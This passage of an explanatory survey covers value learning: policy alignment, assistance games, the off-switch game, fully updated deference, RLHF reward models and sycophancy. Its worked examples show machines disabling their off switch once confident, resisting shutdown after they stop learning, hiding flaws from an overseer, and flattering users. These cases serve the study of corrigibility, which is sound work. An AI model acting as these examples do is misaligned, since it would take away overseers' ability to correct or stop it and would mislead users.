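With the original numbers, going left is worth (0.25 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.25 and going right is worth −0.25. With the new numbers, left is worth (0.125 × 2 − 0.3125 × 0.4) / 0.4375 = 0.29 and right is worth −0.22. The person goes left in both cases, and every other comparison between events also comes out the same. An observer therefore can't tell whether the person thinks the city is fairly likely and likes it, or thinks it is unlikely and likes it twice as much. An observer who sees someone refuse Pascal's mugger faces a similar ambiguity.

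Under the original numbers, the chance of being in Left World is 50% whichever path the person takes. Under the new ones, it is 29% if they go left and 67% if they go right, as though choosing a path were evidence about which world they are in. A reader of Demski's essay objected that someone who thinks the path and the world are independent cannot hold the new beliefs, and Demski agreed that the correlation is weird. A machine could reasonably reject the new numbers here on the grounds of that independence, but not in Newcomb's problem, where the person's choice is evidence about what is in the box.

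Other versions of expected utility theory, including Savage's, do fix the probabilities, because they also require preferences about artificial gambles. One such gamble would give the person fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. But no coin controls the weather, so a machine could only ask people to imagine the gamble. Jeffrey's theory also fixes the probabilities if utility has no upper or lower bound, because c then has to be zero.

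### Knowing the utility function exactly

Demski (2018), in *Policy Alignment*, argues that a machine does not need to separate beliefs from utilities, and that separating them can lead it to do things the person would not want. To isolate this problem, Demski supposes that the person is perfectly rational and that the machine knows their utility function exactly. An ordinary value learner would combine this function with its own beliefs and choose the action a with the highest

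Σ P_machine(s | a) × U_person(s),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world, s. Demski proposes that the machine should instead choose the action with the highest

Σ P_person(s | the machine does a when it has evidence e) × U_person(s).

Demski calls this policy alignment. The machine does what the person, judging by their own beliefs, would want it to do when it receives that evidence. The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation does not change the machine's choice, because the formula uses the person's probabilities and utilities together.

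One of Demski's examples is the counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. On tails it asks a person for $100, and on heads it pays them $10,000, but only if it predicts they would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100. Before the toss, though, a plan to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so some decision theorists think a rational person would pay.

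In another version, a distant digit of pi replaces the coin, and an even digit counts as tails. The machine started with a million digits in its memory, while the person knows at most a hundred. The digit is even, and Omega asks the machine for the money. By the person's beliefs, a plan to pay is worth $4,950, so they want the machine to pay. Demski assumes that the machine also sticks to whatever plan looked best from its starting beliefs. Those beliefs already included the digit, so no plan to pay ever looked good to it, and it refuses. If Omega approached the person instead, the machine might try to stop them from paying.

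Giving the machine less starting knowledge can cause other problems. Demski considers a machine whose starting beliefs cover all computable worlds and include nothing specific about ours. It might think some alien world more probable than Earth and agree to serve alien values here in return for help there, a bargain people would not approve of.

Rohin Shah objected that if the machine knows the digit, it should protect the person from losing money. Demski accepted that the example will not persuade anyone who thinks that paying is wrong, and offered another. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the machine will take half of the money, and $10 otherwise. The machine can press a button to take all of the money or half of it. Its starting knowledge includes a proof of what Omega does, so it knows how much is in the box. Taking all of a known amount is better than taking half, so the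 value learner takes everything and gets $10, whereas a machine that predictably took half would get $500.

A policy-aligned machine would compare the options by the beliefs of the person, who has not seen the proof. If the person thinks that Omega predicts well, taking half looks better, and the machine gets $500. (Demski's comment has this machine taking all the money, but a reply asks whether "half" was meant, and the argument requires half.)

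A commenter doubted that the example was coherent, because a proof of what Omega does should also show what the machine will do, leaving the machine nothing to decide. Demski answered that the machine might not recognise the connection, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. The commenter also thought a value learner with a good decision theory could get the $500 if the proof were not among its starting beliefs. Demski agreed, provided the machine still knew enough to understand the problem. However, nobody knows how to choose such starting beliefs in general.

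Demski's most practical example does not involve a predictor. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if it works and −100 if it fails. The machine is 95% sure the plan will work, so by its beliefs the plan is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. The person thinks the chances are even, so by their beliefs it is worth −45. If there is no time to settle the disagreement, a value learner goes ahead with the plan, while a policy-aligned machine does not. Demski concedes that a value learner might have set up safeguards against such a situation, because people want to be involved in big decisions about their future.

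### The winning lottery ticket

Shah's main counterexample is a machine that knows the winning lottery numbers but has no chance to explain how. A person who doesn't know that the machine has the numbers would rather it didn't buy a ticket. Shah thinks the machine should buy one anyway, since the person will be glad of the money. In *Alignment Newsletter #13* (2018), Shah suspects a misunderstanding but reads the proposal as a case for imitating people instead of inferring what they want. That seems wrong when the machine knows more than they do.

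Demski answers that it depends on what the person thinks of the machine. If they believe its lottery predictions are reliable, they will want it to buy tickets whenever it is confident, and a policy-aligned machine will do so. If they have good reason to think its predictions are unreliable, it makes no sense for them to build a machine that acts on those predictions. This is a good answer for a designer, who has to decide what to build before knowing whether the machine's beliefs are accurate. But the person in Shah's case still loses the prize, because they distrust a machine that happens to be right.

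Shah thinks the examples show only that maximising a utility function is hard, even when the right function is known. In Shah's view, a machine with the true utility function and perfectly accurate beliefs would be good enough, though Shah doubts that anyone could build it. Demski replies that every real machine has to maximise expected utility, which depends on beliefs that may be wrong, and that people would have no reason to trust a machine that could not justify its accuracy to them. Shah also defends separating beliefs from utilities, arguing that new information changes a person's probabilities but, ideally, not their utility function.

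Shah also worries that a machine limited to the person's beliefs could not do better than the person. Demski points out that it could still search through far more plans, or use a forecasting method that the person trusts more than their own judgement. It might also explain a plan until the person approved, but Shah notes that the machine would then be following beliefs that it could manipulate.

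Policy alignment also shares a problem with value learning. Demski assumes a perfectly rational person to make the argument clear, but grants that real people's beliefs are probably incoherent. The machine would still need a normative assumption to decide which of those beliefs were mistakes.

One commenter suggests a compromise in which the machine uses its own beliefs but asks for clarification when its plan differs too much from what the person would approve. That would solve the lottery ticket case whenever there was time to ask. In the counterfactual mugging, the person's answer would depend on how the machine described the situation. A person who hears only that Omega wants $100 may tell the machine to pay, but may tell it to refuse after also hearing that the digit is even.

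## Assistance games, in which a machine learns the goal from the person it serves

A machine that asks for clarification treats its estimate of the person's values as provisional. Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, gave a general formula for such a machine. It starts with many possible utility functions instead of one, and picks the action a with the highest

Σ P(h | a) Σ P(U | h) U(h).

Here h is a complete history of the machine's actions and observations. The first sum runs over all the histories that might follow the action. For each history, the second sum averages the possible utility functions U, weighted by how probable each one is given that history.

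Suppose a machine assigns a 60% probability to someone wanting tea and 40% to their wanting coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so bringing tea without asking has an expected value of 0.6. If the machine asks first, the delay subtracts 0.1, but it will then bring the right drink, so asking is worth 0.9. Asking scores higher under the formula because the weights depend on the whole history, including an answer the machine hasn't heard yet.

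To use Dewey's formula, the designer has to supply P(U | h), the rule for what counts as evidence and how it changes the probabilities. If a request for tea counts as evidence of wanting tea, the designer has assumed that people ask for what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions are therefore part of this rule. A bad rule can give the machine a reason to influence what it learns, as Armstrong discusses in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015).

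### Two players with one reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person part of the model. In their game, now usually called an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

The reward depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the machine's action a_R and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with a prior over θ and updates it by observing the person. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the person teaches the machine about θ. If the machine learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it makes coffee for that person rather than trying to get coffee for itself.

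Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as they would if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting this way is often not best in an assistance game. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

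Suppose θ is 0.52, and the machine starts with all values of θ equally likely and assumes that the person works as if alone. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each item is worth only 1. From two paperclips, the machine would infer that θ is between 0.5 and 1, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. But if the person makes one of each, the machine infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own work but gains 3.2 on the machine's. An observer who assumed the person was working alone would infer a value of θ that is slightly too low, but the person made one of each because it leads to better help.

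Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's current beliefs about θ. This makes the game much easier to solve, though it is still hard. The solution assumes that the person and the machine agreed on their policies beforehand, which real people and machines have not done.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal if someone turns it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. Their machine can take an action at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

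Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to the person it serves with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine defers to a person who reliably knows which case it is, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

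Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the machine's other options. Deferring is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. But the advantage shrinks as the machine's uncertainty falls, and deferring can become worse than the alternatives if the person makes mistakes. In the table, a 10% error rate means that the person stops a good action 10% of the time and allows a bad one 10% of the time.

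| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a reliable person | Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time | Defer to a person who errs 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 7.9 | 6.25 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 7.4 |

At 60%, the machine defers even to the least reliable of these people, and would stop deferring only if the person erred more than 43% of the time. At 90%, it acts without consulting someone who errs 25% of the time. At 99%, it consults only the reliable person, and gains just 0.2 from it.

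Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a machine whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

advantage of deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S measures how strongly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is the loss the machine would expect if the overruling happened at random, as when lightning cuts the power. Deferring is worthwhile only if the person's decisions carry enough information to outweigh that loss.

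Sometimes the machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. Designers also can't simply maximize a machine's uncertainty to make it safe, because it would then be much less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from. But the machine does need some uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a machine with no uncertainty will disable its off switch if the person is not fully rational.

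The theorem also assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that a machine helping a perfectly rational person may sometimes do best to avoid shutdown. Suppose a machine proposes to delete some old files. Only the machine knows whether a backup exists, and only the person knows whether they need the files. All four combinations are equally likely.

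| | Person doesn't need the files | Person needs the files |
|---|---|---|
| Backup exists | 10 | 3 |
| No backup | 5 | −20 |

If the machine always asks, a person who needs the files will refuse, because the average of 3 and −20 is negative. Always asking is worth 3.75 on average. The machine can get 4.5 by deleting the files without asking when there is a backup and asking only when there isn't one. If it could tell the person whether there is a backup, it could do equally well by always asking. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that a limited ability to communicate can make a machine defer less.

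### Three counterexamples

In 2016, researchers at a colloquium series of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, found three cases in which cooperative inverse reinforcement learning fails. In all three, the machine is assumed to have a correct model of the world and to give the right reward function a positive probability.

The first concerns a person with circular preferences, a pattern that laboratory experiments have found. Offered two options at a time, this person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Offered all three, they pick A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3. The machine considers two reward functions equally likely. In the first, A is worth 0, B is worth 10 and C is worth 5, and the second swaps the values of B and C. Showing all three options subtracts 1 from the reward.

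Under either reward function, a rational person offered B and C would take the better one and get 10. Offering all three options would give 10 − 1 = 9, so the machine offers only B and C. The person picks B, and the machine assigns a high probability to the first reward function. But if it had offered all three, the person would have picked C half the time and B only a third of the time, which favours the second reward function. The machine has this information but still treats the choice of B as strong evidence for the first.

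In the second case, a person wants to solve a hard mathematical puzzle but can't do it without a hint, which the machine could give. Suppose a solution is worth 10 and giving a hint subtracts 1. The machine assumes the person is an ideal player who would solve the puzzle unaided, so it calculates that keeping quiet is worth 10 and giving the hint is worth 9. It keeps quiet, the person gives up, and the machine concludes that they didn't want to solve the puzzle.

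In the third case, a machine builds houses, which the person either approves or has torn down. If it builds honestly, with any flaws in plain sight, the house is flawless 80% of the time. It can instead hide any flaws, which always succeeds. An approved honest house is worth 10, and a rejected house is worth 0. The machine is unsure whether an approved house with hidden flaws is worth −100, because the person hates manipulation, or +11, because they love it.

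Building honestly is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the machine thinks the person is equally likely to love or hate manipulation, hiding flaws is worth 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, because an ideal player who hated manipulation would reject the house and get 0. Honesty is therefore better for a single house. But a machine that expects to build at least three houses gains by trying manipulation once, because approval would show that it can earn 11 instead of 8 on every later house. The real person approves because they can't see the flaws. The machine concludes that they love manipulation and keeps hiding flaws, which loses 100 each time.

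All three failures happen because the machine interprets the person's behaviour as the best possible behaviour for someone with their reward function, even when its own model of the world predicts otherwise. Random errors and slight biases don't cause these failures, because the evidence still favours the right reward function on average.

If someone can supply a realistic model of the person, a designer can avoid these particular failures by having the machine respond to that model instead of to an ideal player. The machine would then predict that the puzzle solver will give up without a hint, and would not treat giving up as evidence of indifference.

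### Whether to read actions as signals

The machine must also account for whether people are trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a game in which a person and a robot add to a stack of two blocks. The person places one block, then the robot places one. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Only the person knows which shape they want.

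A standard inferring robot assumes that the person builds as if alone. Someone who wants the wide shape has to place their block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape is equally happy with either position. If the robot's prior probability for the wide shape is b and the person places a block at the side, the probability rises to at most

2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2, this is only one third, so the robot places its own block on top and finishes the tall shape. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have placed its block at the side, which also finishes the tall shape. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, no move by the person can correct it.

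The robot can avoid this by treating the person's move as a deliberate signal. A person who wants the tall shape can show it by placing the first block on top, without giving anything up, so the robot can conclude from a block at the side that the person wants the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works from any starting belief if the person is close to perfectly rational and can signal each goal differently without giving anything up. They checked this by calculation, without human participants.

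A robot that looks for signals does worse than a standard robot with people who aren't signalling. Suppose they want the wide shape 20% of the time, as the robot believes, and build as if alone. The standard robot builds the wrong shape in those 20% of cases. The robot that looks for signals gets the wide shape right but misreads half the people who want the tall one, so it is wrong 40% of the time. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves more generally that, in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that takes actions literally and a person who teaches do better together than a robot that expects teaching and a person who doesn't teach.

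### A machine that has finished learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that the off-switch game is limited because the person's decision about the switch is the machine's only source of information. Suppose the machine in the first row of the table could disable its switch, find out for itself whether the action is good, and act only if it is. If investigating lowers the payoff by 0.5, this plan is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. Deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 4.6, so the machine disables the switch.

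MIRI's researchers call the general objection the problem of fully updated deference. A machine defers because it can learn about the goal from the person's decisions. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, and if it can foresee that point, it may resist shutdown earlier to make sure it gets there. This is harmless if the machine ends up with the right goal, but its initial uncertainty no longer protects people if it ends up with the wrong one.

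*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that has learned to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its makers argue that it should let them switch it off, because they know the colour and it doesn't. The machine asks them what the colour is, learns that it is red, and then has no further reason to defer to them.

The essay also reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-authored both 2016 papers and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. Russell replies that the machine could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its prior assigned the true goal zero probability. With a better prior, it would keep observing, asking permission and acting cautiously. Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops investigating when it no longer expects to learn enough to make further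 investigation worthwhile, which can happen well before it is certain. It then maximises the average of the remaining utility functions, which may be far from what people value.

Russell also argues that a small error would do little harm. If maximising the learned function still gives people 99.9% of what they could have had, they will probably do far better than they would without the machine. This argument is hard to dispute, but it defines a small error by its consequences. Skalse and Abate's results on misspecification show that a slight mistake about how people choose can lead to a large error in the inferred reward, so it is unclear whether the errors would be small in Russell's sense.

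Other defenders accept that a machine which understands people's values might refuse to be switched off, just as good parents would not kill themselves because a furious toddler wished them dead. They add that a machine with billions of years ahead of it would have time to learn slowly, and that spending a thousand years on a single question would be worthwhile if the answer had more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of everything afterwards. This defence works only if the machine has the right set of possible goals and interprets the evidence correctly.

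Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how a programming error could break that condition. In the example, a risky plan is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe plan is worth 1. The person knows the risky plan's value and can tell the machine. However, the machine's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that turns the −50 into +54, and a machine with this error takes the risky plan whatever the person tells it. The −50 outcome therefore occurs in 5% of cases and lowers the expected value by 2.5, which is more than the other cases add.

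An off switch does not help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the faulty machine learns what the person knows and still calculates that it should carry on. If the designers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the person can tell the machine to follow the safe plan and shut it down if it doesn't. This arrangement is worth 1 when the machine works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. The loss returns if the faulty machine can avoid the situation in which the switch works. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working machine shut down. A reward exactly equal to what the machine expects from continuing works only if avoiding the switch lowers its expected reward.

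*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers environments that include both an off switch and a way for the machine to replace its rewards with a large constant. It proves that, across these environments, no single reward function that a machine maximises can meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility, the property of accepting shutdown and correction. It instead proposes giving the machine several reward functions in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task.

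### Assistance games with real people

Until recently, most assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in the building game Minecraft. The person sees a blueprint of a house and the assistant doesn't. Both gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 point for each incorrect placement or removal.

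A standard reinforcement learning method failed. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Laidlaw and colleagues instead used a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search procedure to plan the assistant's moves from those predictions.

Training the assistant required a simulated person, and the researchers compared eight. Two of these chose actions to maximise reward, one almost perfectly and the other roughly according to the Boltzmann model. Both were poor imitations of people, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real players. The assistants trained with these two were the least helpful. The best assistants were trained with simulated people that combined imitation of recorded players with some planning.

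With one of these simulated people, the assistant reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or remove from 245 to 179, and built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced it only to 241. Laidlaw and colleagues then asked 16 people to build the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone and with each of three helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the participants gave the new assistant an average of 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, as it often removed the other wrong blocks after someone removed one or two.

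The experiment is good evidence that a machine can help people while it is still unsure of their goal. But the goal was an exact blueprint that the experimenters had given the players, who had no reason to change their minds about it. The experiment did not test whether the method works for goals that people have only partly formed.

Language models often have a similar task, because people's requests leave things out. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), researchers gave four families of models a person's plan and asked them to identify all the person's goals, including hidden ones. The best model found 75% of the hidden goals in one set of problems. None of the models asked a question, but their instructions were to give an answer, so this doesn't show that they would never ask.

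In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask clarifying questions. Their method uses the same reasoning as an assistance game, though they don't call it one. They define the value of a question as the expected utility of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected utility of the best action now. In the off-switch example, consulting a reliable person is worth 6 − 0 = 6 by this measure. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, asking about the table is probably worth more than asking about the food.

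Researchers took detailed descriptions of images, removed some of the details, and rewrote the rest as short requests. A model in training could question a simulated user who knew the full description, and was rewarded for the share of missing details it recovered. In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped people match reference images significantly better than the original model, with fewer questions and in less time. As in Minecraft, the researchers supplied the target.

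*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant without inferring the person's goal. The assistant learns to help people quickly reach situations where they have many choices, so it writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the important design decisions to the person. This suits programmers, but people sometimes want fewer choices. Beth, for example, took a long detour to avoid the donut shop and would not want an assistant to take her there.

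## Reward models trained on people's comparisons of AI answers

Most companies that build chatbots collect a simpler kind of evidence by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the chatbot is trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the most widely used form of value learning. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls it the dominant way of fitting language models to human preferences.

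### From comparisons to a reward

Researchers first used the method on video games and simulated robots, where people can often see which of two clips looks better without being able to write a scoring rule. For a chatbot, they begin with a language model that already predicts text and has usually had further training on answers written by people. The model writes two answers, A and B, and a person called a rater picks one. If the answers have rewards r(A) and r(B), the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the rater picks A as

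P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β = 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, which for each comparison is −log of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%. Because the network takes text as input, it can also score answers that nobody has rated.

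The chatbot then learns to maximise

average reward − λ × (divergence from the original model).

The second term penalizes the chatbot for changing too much, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, the chatbot gives the higher-reward answer 73% of the time when λ = 1 and 99% of the time when λ = 0.2.

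The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all choices come from one rater with one stable scale of value. It also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the difference in reward between the two answers, so if a wrong date and an open insult each lower an answer's reward by 1, raters should miss them equally often.

The model can infer how far apart two rewards are only if people's comparisons contain some errors. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that a person who compared outcomes and never erred would reveal only the order of those outcomes, which is not enough to choose between gambles. RLHF estimates the distance by treating frequent disagreement about two answers as a sign that their rewards are close.

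### Comparing outcomes or decisions

Knox and colleagues tested what people compare when they watch two clips. Researchers usually assume that people compare the total reward within each clip. Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each equally often, though most people would prefer the first.

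Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare regret instead. A clip's regret is the best return available at its start, minus both the reward within the clip and the best return still available at its end. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) works through the example. The clip in which the vehicle moves towards the goal has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because the vehicle has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. If regret replaces reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, people should pick the clip with zero regret 98% of the time.

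In the experiment, people recruited online learned a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. Knox and colleagues removed people who seemed not to understand the game, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

| Model of the choices | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
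|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Total reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicted the choices better than the other model, though neither predicted them well. When Knox and colleagues inferred rewards from small sets of these choices, the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often. With large sets, both models led to near-perfect driving.

The wrong assumption can reverse a goal. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the vehicle gains 1 point per step instead of losing 1. Both clips have the same length, so the difference between their totals stays the same, and the usual model predicts the same choices. But the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever, so regret changes, because it depends on which decisions are best.

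This matters less for chatbots at present. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) points out that most training treats a chatbot's answer as a single step, and for single steps the difference between the two models largely disappears. The difference would return if raters compared long conversations or the work of a program that takes many actions.

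Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found a problem with assuming a stable scale. They tried to make people's choices fit a chosen model of human preference by showing them the relevant totals, training them, or changing only the wording of the question. Each method had a significant effect for at least one model, though the rewards in the game stayed the same. Changing the wording had a less consistent effect than the other two methods. The researchers also cite studies in which people who knew their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. They conclude that ratings are more like survey answers than observations of a fixed preference.

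Attention affects the errors too. Merker, Walker and Bobu note in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) that the Bradley-Terry formula does not include attention. Someone who compares two ways for a robot to carry coffee may watch a laptop and forget how close the cup comes to a person. In their user study, telling people which features to look at significantly improved the inferred rewards. If chatbot raters are similar, they will miss a wrong date in a fluent paragraph more often than an insult, even if they care equally about both.

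### One reward for many raters

A company usually trains a reward model on the pooled choices of many raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. Its hypothetical example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. The chatbot could mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families, but 80% of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something else.

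| | Mentions the grant | Leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Utility for high-income users (80%) | 0.9 | 1 |
| Utility for low-income users (20%) | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Share of comparisons won | 20% | 80% |

The answer that mentions the grant has the higher average utility, but the reward model learns to score the answer that omits it higher. To predict that answer's 80% win rate, the model must give it a reward log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher. The result would be the same if low-income users cared a hundred times as much, because each comparison records only which answer someone preferred.

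Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average share of wins against the others. With more than two answers, the majority's favorite can lose. Suppose 60% of users have high incomes and 40% have low incomes. High-income users most prefer an answer that leaves the grant out, then one that gives it a sentence, then one that gives it a page. Low-income users prefer the sentence, then the page, then leaving the grant out. The reward model ranks the one-sentence answer first, with an average share of 70%, although most users prefer the answer that leaves the grant out, which averages 60%.

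- Leaving it out wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its Borda count is 0.6.
- The sentence wins 40% against leaving it out and 100% against the page, so its count is 0.7.
- The page wins 40% against leaving it out and none against the sentence, so its count is 0.2.

The reward model therefore ranks the sentence first, although 60% of users would rather leave the grant out. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of the Borda count, under which an option can lose even if it beats every other one head-to-head. The minority's choice wins here because everyone ranks the page below the sentence, and it would win even if the minority hardly cared. If nobody had compared the page with anything, leaving the grant out would have won.

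Raters can also gain by lying. If the high-income users claimed to prefer the page to the sentence, the sentence's count would fall to 0.4 and the page's would rise to 0.5, so leaving the grant out would win with 0.6.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons still ranks answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved pattern for every answer. The grant breaks this condition because people disagree about it far more than about most advice. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, no matter how many it has.

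Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this can lower users' average utility. They assume that each user has their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and compares answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, making their own errors. At β = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. At this β, if each user makes only one comparison, every method achieves less than 40% of the best possible average utility for some population. RLHF can do much worse when it has to stay close to the original model, and its losses can grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback comes close to the theoretical limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a majority of comparisons. These results describe worst cases, and the methods may do much better with a real population of users.

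Average utility is also a disputable standard, because it depends on an assumption about how to compare different people's utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a system that gave full weight to strong preferences could serve the people with the most extreme ones.

Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. In a set of comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, some raters judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of judgment separately and on both together. They then tested the models on "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

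| Training data | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A reward model can predict a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range shows disagreement in the data. One such model ranked the harmful answer higher in 32.1% of cases when it used the average score, and in 13.4% when it used a score near the bottom of the range. Its agreement with raters on helpfulness was 66.2% either way. The method can detect a conflict between two standards without anyone labelling which raters used which standard. But ranking answers by their lowest plausible score is a cautious choice, and the comparisons do not show that users want that much caution.

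### Flattery and over-optimisation

Raters can also share a bias, which averaging over more raters does not remove. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues of Anthropic's comparisons. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training against reward models sometimes made chatbots less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) says that accounts of such failures, including one from OpenAI, explain them by training that gave too much weight to people's short-term preferences.

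Shapira and colleagues work out when training makes a chatbot agree more often with a user's false belief. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward / λ), so agreement becomes more common exactly when this multiplier is larger, on average, for answers that agree than for answers that correct the user. When training changes the model only slightly, comparing the two groups' average rewards is enough. Under stronger training, a few answers with very high rewards can determine whether agreement becomes more common.

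Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief half the time and corrects it the other half. Every correction has a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90% are clumsy and have a reward of 0, and 10% are charming and have a reward of 3. Corrections therefore have a higher average reward than agreeing answers, 1 compared with 0.3. Weaker training, with λ = 2, reduces agreement from 50% to 45%. Stronger training, with λ = 0.5, raises it to 85%, and nearly all of the agreeing answers are then charming. A developer who tested only the weaker training would conclude that the reward model discouraged flattery.

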